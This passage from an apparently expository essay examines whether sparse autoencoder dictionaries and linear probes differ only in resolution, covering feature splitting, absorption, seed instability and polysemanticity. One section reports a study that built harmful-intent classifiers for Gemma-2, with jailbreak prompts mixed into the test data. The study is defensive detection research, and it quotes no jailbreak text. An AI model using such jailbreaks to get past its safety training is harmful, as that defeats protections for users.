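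Leask and colleagues treat the new latents as a failure because they were looking for canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. By that standard, a dictionary without a "make sure" latent is incomplete. The resolution claim is weaker because the refinement test allows parts of the finer explanation to be dropped as well as merged, so the 657 new latents fit the claim.

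Latents that resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary are harder to explain with a single resolution parameter. Leask and colleagues give an example with coloured shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". The penalty favours the second description because it has fewer active latents, but that description adds no detail about the shape. When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of related latents into smaller dictionaries, L0 almost always fell, which suggests that much of the extra width is used to describe the same things with fewer active latents.

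### Taking a latent apart

To find out how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

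Overall, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of the meta-latents behind one latent and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. The unexplained 45% of the variance could also include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts captures.

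The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest matches from that dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. The coarse latents therefore look like the basic parts, and many of the fine ones look like compounds that the sparsity penalty produced. This is the reverse of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, in which the fine latents are the real features and the coarse ones are summaries.

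Later theory also counts against the idea of a final set of true features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that widening a dictionary refines its categories until every separate direction in the data has its own latent. At that point the dictionary is little more than a list of the activations. We also can't infer from splitting whether the network organises its concepts in a hierarchy, because dictionary learning splits hierarchies either way.

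### Latents with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more serious problem when they tested whether latents correspond to the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma-2 2B's activations and looked for latents that matched the probes. In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

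Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually did. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared. They call this pattern feature absorption.

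The sparsity penalty causes this. The feature "starts with S" is present whenever "short" occurs, so a dictionary that represented the two separately would need two active latents for the word. If the "short" latent's direction includes the S component, the general "starts with S" latent can stay inactive with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the general latent became inactive wherever the specific one was active.

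The same dictionaries also contain clean splits. In one, at layer 0, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Merging the two recovers the general concept, and their labels show that they belong together. In principle, merging latent 6510 with the "short" latent and any others that have absorbed part of the concept would also recover "starts with S". But the label "short" doesn't show that its latent should be included, and Chanin and colleagues could identify it only because they had a probe trained on the right answers. The obvious label for latent 6510 is also false at any resolution, because a reader who uses the latent to check for words starting with S will miss some.

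Bussmann and colleagues followed the same process across dictionary sizes in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents included one that was active on female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. The larger dictionary therefore hides that the model treats "Lily" as a female name.

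Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds made by others. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, and no choice of settings removed it. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

Splitting may depend on sparsity rather than width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recovery of a general latent for words starting with "a" worsened as width increased, then improved at the largest widths. This pattern disappeared once the sparsity of the narrower dictionaries matched that of the widest. Wide dictionaries also tended to recover general and specific concepts together. If this holds in other cases, a general latent disappears because the limit on active latents is too tight, rather than because the dictionary has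 reached a finer level of description.

### Splits that make no sense

A split can also lack any conceptual basis. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps people check automatically generated labels, and defines incoherent splitting as the division of one concept between two latents along an arbitrary boundary. Three interpretability researchers used the software on 16,384 latents from Gemma-2 9B. One noticed a latent active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each latent looked fine by itself, and the researcher could see the problem only by comparing them.

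The three researchers' sessions yielded 57, 18 and 42 latents in this category, at most about a third of one percent of the total. These counts are probably too low. They include labels that a classifier extended from a few human judgements, and each session found only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in a reference set that took longer to prepare. By default, the software also preselects pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, so it could easily miss absorption into a latent that points mostly in another direction, as "short" does.

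*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a more extreme case from the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small's dictionary spread one two-valued fact about position over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on its own small set of sentences, and the sets had no apparent meaning. Listing ten such latents takes more space than stating the fact but isn't more informative.

### Training the sizes together

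One response is to make the dictionaries nest. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. For Gemma-2 2B these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every cut-off:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. The first 2,048 therefore have to describe the word "short" without help from a specialised latent further down the list. This discourages a general "starts with S" latent from developing a hole, because the hole would increase the error at the first cut-off.

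Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width and the same L0 of 40. The absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the number of latents needed to identify a first letter fell from three to one. Training took about 50% longer, and the variance explained fell from 72% to 70%.

A Matryoshka SAE passes the refinement test by design, because deleting every latent after 2,048 gives exactly the coarser dictionary. The small penalty for nesting also resembles the information-theoretic result that nested descriptions usually need few extra bits. But training imposes this nesting, so it doesn't show that separately trained dictionaries are coarse and fine views of the same thing. It also doesn't show which latents are right. On models that play only chess or Othello, where researchers know the true state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs recovered that state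 about as well as other designs but no better. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents at different sparsity levels or in different training runs.

Two dictionaries with the same width, the same L0 and nearly the same error led to very different conclusions about whether any latent tracks a word's first letter. A difference in resolution can't explain that, which is a problem for the single-parameter claim. The conclusions differed because of the training objective, which in one case required the early latents to work without the later ones.

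### Choosing a size by counting bits

Another response keeps ordinary dictionaries but replaces L0 with a better measure of length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending an activation to a friend who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strong each one is. If the dictionary has D latents and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

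L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

This combines the two settings into one rate, as the claim requires. A typical GPT-2 dictionary, with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token text. Only one would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The best dictionary lies between these extremes, whereas minimising L0 alone would favour the one with a latent for every text.

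To find it, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the largest acceptable error, train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all meet it, and work out how precisely each one must record its strengths. They then pick the SAE with the shortest description, which they call the minimal description length SAE (MDL-SAE). They tried the full procedure on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active latents learned whole digits. The MDL-SAE learned pen strokes, which many digits share. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied the same principle to vision models, using dictionaries whose latents come in blocks. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four latents.

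The error tolerance is the closest thing dictionary learning has to a single resolution parameter, because once it is set, the shortest description determines both width and L0. Applying the formula to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, again with 7 bits per strength, gives about 584 bits for the narrowest, 904 for the one with 12,288 latents and 1,035 for the widest. Each increase in width lengthens the description and reduces the error, so none of the eight is worse than another on both counts, and they all pass the frontier test against one another. They would probably fail it against some alternatives, because the penalty used to train them also shrinks the strengths of active latents, which adds avoidable error.

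Counting bits can also distinguish useful splits from wasteful ones. Suppose two properties each occur in 10% of activations, and each has its own latent. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both properties occur always lowers L0. But if the properties are independent, the number of bits needed to record which latents are active rises slightly, from 0.938 to 0.954. If they occur together in 8% of activations, it falls to 0.685, so the third latent is worth having.

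It is less clear that counting bits prevents absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, the general feature occurred 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, always with the general one. The table gives the number of bits needed to record which of the two latents are active.

| Dictionary | Average active latents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents intact, recorded separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
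| General latent absorbed, recorded separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Both latents intact, specific one recorded only if the general one is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The absorbed dictionary is simpler than the honest one by either measure if the message records each latent separately, as an ordinary SAE's would. The honest dictionary's message is shorter only if the code uses the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a code always takes fewer bits than the absorbed version, and they propose building the hierarchy into the SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that several groups have since done so, including one whose dictionary links general and specific latents in a set of trees. The two measures still rank the three candidates differently, since the absorbed dictionary is the simplest by L0 and the hierarchical one is the simplest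 by bits. The common-scale test can therefore fail within a single method.

### One width for every concept

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, suppose that each layer has an ideal number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents must omit or merge some concepts, and one with more has unused or duplicate latents. But a dictionary can be too wide for one concept and too narrow for another. Chanin and colleagues found no split for "starts with N" in the dictionary where "starts with L" had split by case. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts in eight datasets, and found that the effect of dictionary width varied with the dataset.

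A single resolution parameter is compatible with uneven detail because, as in the three-bit example, details that reduce the error too little get left out. Describing common and large patterns finely reduces the error most, which may be why Lily had her own latent in a model trained on children's stories. But someone who wants a fine account of how a model refuses harmful requests and only a rough account of its spelling can't get both by choosing a width. They would have to change the training text or combine dictionaries of different sizes, which means setting the resolution separately for each subject.

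## Sparse dictionaries of the same size

The equal-resolution test is easy to run on sparse dictionaries. SAE training starts from random weights, so changing the random seed that sets those weights gives a second dictionary with the same training data, width and limit on active latents. If a single resolution parameter explains disagreement between interpretability methods, the two dictionaries should agree.

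### What changes with the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth block of neurons in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%.

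These percentages are slightly uncertain. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53% for what looks like the same setup and criterion. The pairing method matters less, since letting each latent pair with its nearest neighbour, even one already paired with another latent, left the share almost unchanged.

In these experiments the share fell as the dictionaries got wider. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found no such uniform trend. The paper calls a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 small, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

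SAE design has a clearer effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents. One of them, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
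| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older dictionary design, which penalizes strengths, is the most repeatable but the least accurate in the table. It reconstructs activations noticeably worse than TopK at about the same L0, so it does worse on the frontier test.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, where they report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is the average cosine similarity of the paired latents, which isn't comparable with the share of latents that have a counterpart. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the latents would have no counterpart.

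Song and colleagues also give conditions under which TopK dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their latents. The dictionary has to reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly with k active latents, and no two combinations of k latents may produce the same activation. On artificial data with 16 known directions, TopK SAEs given the true width and k recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97. Dictionaries for language models leave some reconstruction error, and nobody knows the true width or k, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

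More training data makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. For a dictionary trained on five million tokens, only 2% did. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after ten billion tokens.

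### Unshared latents can still make sense

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents were just noise. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored the description by how well it predicted which passages would activate the latent. Latents that recurred across more seeds scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one dictionary also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The algorithm paired it with a latent that was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

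The unshared latents do seem less important to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the high-scoring descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. This evidence suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds share most of the latents the model relies on and differ mainly in latents for rare spelling patterns.

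### Massive activations

Some of the most important latents also fail to recur because of massive activations, a few enormous values that language models produce at certain tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along one direction, the first principal component.

A TopK SAE can reproduce this direction with a single latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it does not inherently favor the single latent, and each seed ends up with a different set. Ablating one latent in such a set upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these latents top any ranking by importance. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important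 latents recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked latents failed to recur, but not why so many of the others did.

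They found that adding a penalty on strengths to TopK on GPT-2 small raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Agreement among the most important latents therefore rose sharply at nearly the same rate and distortion. They also found that dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If a single direction accounts for nearly all the measured error, two dictionaries with equal scores may differ greatly in how well they describe everything else.

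### Two samples from one larger set?

A defender of the single-parameter claim can reply that each dictionary contains only part of a larger common set of features, so two dictionaries can differ without contradicting each other.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of a population, with a method called capture-recapture (described in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018). If every member is equally likely to be caught, the share of the second sample that also appeared in the first should match the share of the population that the first sample caught. For Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries, this gives an estimate of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 latents, for the common set that both draw from.

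Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all, so the assumption of equal chances can be checked. If each dictionary had a 42% chance of containing any given latent, a latent from one would be missing from all eight others with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The actual figure was about 35%, so this simple version of the reply is wrong.

The defender can suppose instead that some latents are much harder to find than others. This would fit almost any data, including these, so it needs other evidence to support it. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) illustrates the problem using rabbits. If rabbits vary in how easily they are caught, no amount of data can rule out a large number that remain unseen. If the defender is right, new latents should become scarce as researchers add seeds, and latents that appear in only one small dictionary should turn up in larger ones.

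The evidence on the first point is unfavourable but limited. The share of latents unique to one dictionary fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero. But they used nine seeds, which is few for judging what value the curve approaches.

The best evidence on the second point comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which proposes that dictionaries recover the most common members of one fixed set of features first and add rarer ones as they widen. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, and more common latents generally persisted more often. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. This is good evidence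 for a common core, but the reply is about the latents outside it. To support the reply, someone would need to take latents that appear under only one seed and find them in a much wider dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different explanation for the unstable latents. Individually, these latents rarely recur, but the region of activation space they cover does. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it differently. In that case, there is no common set of latents to complete, and combining the dictionaries would mostly describe the same region twice. The researchers don't claim that every unstable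 latent arises this way.

Both grids can be accurate, but neither is finer than the other, so this explanation doesn't help the single-parameter claim.

### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

Rate and distortion may also leave open how interpretable a dictionary's latents are. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this with a simple model of where activations come from:

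x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ.

Each v is the direction of a true concept, and each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The model also specifies how often each combination of concepts occurs. For a dictionary with m latents whose directions are d₁ to dₘ, they define polysemanticity as

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ)).

P measures how far each latent's direction is from that of the closest concept. A latent that matches one concept exactly scores 0, an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of four scores 0.75. A dictionary is monosemantic if P = 0. Computing P requires knowing the true concepts, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model.

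With the rate R as the average number of active latents and the distortion D as the mean squared error, they define

R*(D₀, P₀) = min R, over all SAEs with D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀.

(Strictly, this is an infimum, because there may be no SAE that reaches the minimum.) By their monotonicity theorem, R* never rises when P₀ rises. A looser limit on polysemanticity allows every SAE that the stricter limit allowed, and perhaps some others, so the lowest rate can't go up. The same argument applies to the lowest distortion at a given rate.

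This holds for any data and any type of SAE, but it is a weak result because the lowest rate can stay the same as interpretability increases. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Mencattini and colleagues' comment that greater monosemanticity is "never a free lunch". A badly trained dictionary could also improve on all three measures at once.

To show that there can be a real cost, they add assumptions. The concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the SAE has no added constants, and each latent contributes whole concepts or nothing. A monosemantic dictionary also never reports a concept that is absent or reports the same one twice. They show that these last restrictions do no harm, because lifting them can't improve the rate or the distortion. For any monosemantic dictionary of this kind,

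D + R = the expected number of active concepts.

Reporting a concept that is present adds one active latent to the rate, and leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error.

### Two concepts that usually occur together

Suppose concepts A and B are both present in 40% of activations, A alone in 5% and B alone in 5%. The expected number of active concepts is 0.9. Three possible dictionaries are:

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
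|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for A and B, both allowed at once | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate latents for A and B, one allowed at a time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One latent for A and B together | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The mixed latent is active whenever either concept is present and always contributes both, so it is wrong only in the 10% of cases where one concept occurs alone. Rate and distortion add up to 0.9 in the first two rows, as the identity implies, but to only 0.6 in the third. A monosemantic dictionary would need a rate of at least 0.8 to reduce its distortion to 0.10. Assuming that latents contribute whole concepts understates the advantage of mixing, because a real latent could be half as strong when A occurs alone, which would halve the error.

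In this example, the mixed latent beats the one-at-a-time dictionary whenever A and B occur together more often than exactly one of them occurs. If they occur together in 25% of activations and each occurs alone in 12.5%, both dictionaries have a rate of 0.50 and a distortion of 0.25. Those two numbers therefore can't distinguish the dictionaries, although one has a polysemanticity of 0 and the other 0.5. The mixed dictionary also has one fewer latent, which isn't included in this measure of rate.

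Mencattini and colleagues work out similar conditions for three concepts and two latents. Suppose one latent represents the third concept and both latents may be active at once. It is then better to use the other latent jointly for the first two concepts than for the second alone whenever the second occurs more often with the first than without it. This depends on how often the concepts occur together, and correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, two independent concepts that are each present 90% of the time are uncorrelated, but they occur together in 81% of cases and separately in only 18%, so a joint latent is better.

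Real dictionaries contain latents that look like such mixtures. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate ones for these, but it could also use 128 latents at a time instead of 32, so it had a higher permitted rate as well as more width. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity at the same rate and distortion requires different training data. This follows from their model if the dictionary is already the best possible one, but real dictionaries may not be.

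### Testing the trade-off

They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, varying the number of active latents from one to eight and the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. Requiring purer latents raised the distortion at a given rate and the rate at a given distortion. This was expected, because tightening a limit can never improve the best dictionary that meets it. The effect also doesn't depend on assuming that all concept directions are perpendicular, since 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions.

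Researchers working with real models have to use proxies for interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of them on published TopK and ReLU dictionaries for Gemma. (They also list GPT-2 dictionaries among their contributions, but report results only for Gemma.) They took every pair in which one dictionary was no higher than the other in either rate or distortion, and lower in at least one. They reasoned that this dictionary should be the more polysemantic, and measured the fraction of pairs that each proxy ranked in the opposite order. A perfect proxy would score 0 and a random one about 0.5.

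On the TopK dictionaries, the score based on a language model's descriptions of latents reversed the order in 89% of pairs, and a score based on removing unwanted knowledge reversed it in 76%. The best proxy, which measures how well a few latents can detect a known concept, still reversed it in 35%. On the ReLU dictionaries, this proxy reversed the order in 71% of pairs, and the description score reversed it in 99%.

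The proxies don't follow the predicted pattern in these results, but a perfect measure of polysemanticity might not either. The theorem is about the purest dictionary possible within each limit, while the test compares whichever dictionaries people trained. If one of these is wasteful, inaccurate and full of mixed latents, another can be better on all three counts, and a correct measurement would then count as a reversal. The description score's failure could therefore come from the score, from dictionaries far from the frontier, or from both.

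The two-concept example doesn't have this problem, and is enough to show that rate and distortion don't determine how interpretable a dictionary is. So choosing a level of polysemanticity requires a second parameter besides resolution.

### Charging for the labels

A defender could try to keep a single parameter by counting interpretability as part of description length. Mencattini and colleagues, like Ayonrinde and colleagues before them, assume that the receiver already has the dictionary, so they don't count the length of any explanation of what its latents mean. A human reader needs that explanation. If labels counted towards the rate, mixed latents would add more to it, because "Mathematical transforms, electrical transformers or the Transformers films" is a longer label than "electrical transformers".

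The reader needs each label only once but needs a new list of active latents for every token. The typical GPT-2 dictionary from the previous section has 25,000 latents and messages of 1,405 bits per token. If mixing made every label 20 bits longer, it would add 500,000 bits in total. Spread over a million tokens, that is half a bit per token, far too little to affect the choice of dictionary. The defender could give labels more weight or count fewer tokens, but either choice brings back a second parameter.

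The length of a label also depends on the reader's vocabulary. If a reader has a single word for "A and B together", the mixed latent is as easy to label as a pure one. The rate would then depend on the reader as well as on the network and the explanation, and two readers could rank the same dictionaries differently without either making a mistake. Counting labels also wouldn't settle the disagreement between seeds, because two dictionaries can have equally short labels for different latents.

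## Probes and sparse dictionaries on the same concept

Researchers can compare probes and sparse dictionaries directly by testing both on one concept, with the same activations and human labels, and counting each method's mistakes. The labels are then the fidelity target for both methods, so a single resolution parameter should account for any disagreement between them.

### Detecting harmful intent

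In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They expected dictionaries to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a few latents for harm should capture the concept and little else. A linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it has more room to learn accidental features of the training prompts.

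The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections tested the classifiers out of distribution, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training set. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B.

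The linear probe was nearly perfect, even out of distribution. The best single dictionary latent did worse. Training the dictionaries further on chat transcripts helped, and their best latent sometimes came close to the probe but never matched it. Classifiers that combined five or more latents almost matched the probe on prompts like those in training. On unfamiliar prompts, these classifiers lost more accuracy than the probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

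The comparison slightly understates what the dictionaries contributed. One of the latents that best separated the original datasets seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which benefited the linear probe too.

The probe finds harmful intent along one direction, but no single latent in the dictionary matches it. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The model may have no unified concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe adds up many simpler concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the dictionary may have missed it. Such a miss is plausible, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data while explaining about 71% of the variance.

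The single-parameter claim fits better if the probe adds up simpler concepts. Harmful intent would then be a coarse concept made of finer latents, and a classifier should match the probe once it can use enough of them.

### From one latent to a full probe

A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k latents. To build one, researchers compare each latent's average strength on examples with and without the concept, keep the k latents with the largest differences, and fit a weight to each:

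score = b + Σ wᵢfᵢ, over the k chosen latents,

where fᵢ is the strength of latent i and b is a constant. At k = 1 this tests a single latent. Raising k works like turning a dial towards a full probe.

The SAE's equations show what lies at the far end. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i, a linear probe with weights w gives the reconstructed activation x̂ a score of

w·x̂ = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant.

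A classifier that can use every latent can therefore copy any linear probe of the reconstruction by setting each weight to w·dᵢ. It can't copy the remainder, w·(x − x̂), this way, because that depends on the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on reconstructions did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the dictionary loses some relevant information.

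k-sparse probes also pass the refinement test by design when researchers choose latents by average difference. The ranking doesn't depend on k, so a ten-latent probe contains all the latents of the five-latent one, although their weights may change.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) measured how quickly the gap closes, using sentences generated from a small grammar with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Single latents correlated with these properties much more weakly than linear probes did. Most latents were informative about only one property, but each property was spread over many latents. As k rose, performance began to level off at about ten latents for most dictionaries, by which point it had reached most of the full probe's performance. Performance with older ReLU dictionaries was still improving at 50.

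For these simple concepts, much of the disagreement between a probe and a dictionary therefore comes from comparing the probe with only one latent. Someone who looks for a single "past tense" latent may conclude that the dictionary represents tense poorly, when ten latents together represent it well. A resolution parameter can explain this kind of conflict.

The gap is harder to close on ordinary text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ran their main tests on Gemma-2 9B. Raising k or using dictionaries with more active latents improved the average score, while dictionary width mattered little.

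To find out whether dictionaries add anything in practice, the researchers imagined a user who picks the best method for each task on validation data. The user could choose from five standard methods, with or without dictionary probes that used 16 and 128 latents. When dictionary probes were available, the user chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without them. Dictionary probes brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare, and they didn't beat logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong.

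Overall, dictionary probes won on only 2.2% of the tasks. In a test on 60 tasks, they won on 19.6% when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text and the rival probes saw only the last token. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the rivals could also use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, where dictionaries' early advantages disappeared against stronger rivals.

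### Which explanation is the shorter one?

If the linear probe is a finer explanation than the k-sparse probe, it should also be longer, but whether it is longer depends on how we measure length. If we count directions, a linear probe uses one and a five-latent probe uses five. The linear probe is then both shorter and more accurate, so the five-latent probe fails the frontier test.

Counting bits reverses the order. In Gemma-2 2B, a direction consists of 2,304 numbers, which take 16,128 bits at 7 bits each. Naming five latents from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 70 bits, and their weights take another 35. If the reader already has the dictionary, the five-latent probe is now a shorter but less accurate explanation than the linear probe. The two methods therefore fail the common-scale test for rate.

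A sparse dictionary that reconstructs activations more faithfully can be less useful for finding concepts. Mueller and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B explained about 99% of the variance in activations, with half of their latents active at once. Their TopK dictionaries explained 78%, with fewer than 1% active, yet k-sparse probes built on them matched the concept labels better at every k.

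### New inputs and faulty labels

A larger k can't make up for something missing from the training examples. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Given one sentence with the phrase and one without, a single latent ranked them correctly 99% of the time. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the rate fell to 64%. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

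A defender of the single-parameter claim could say that this latent is merely too fine, since it represents "living room" in English rather than the general concept. The dictionary may well have another latent for the French phrase, but it would probably be inactive on all the English training sentences, with or without the phrase, so it would rank last. Even a probe that included it would have no data to set its weight.

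Irrelevant latents explain little of the drop. When the researchers kept only the most relevant of eight latents, as ranked by a language model, the score on the translated sentences rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

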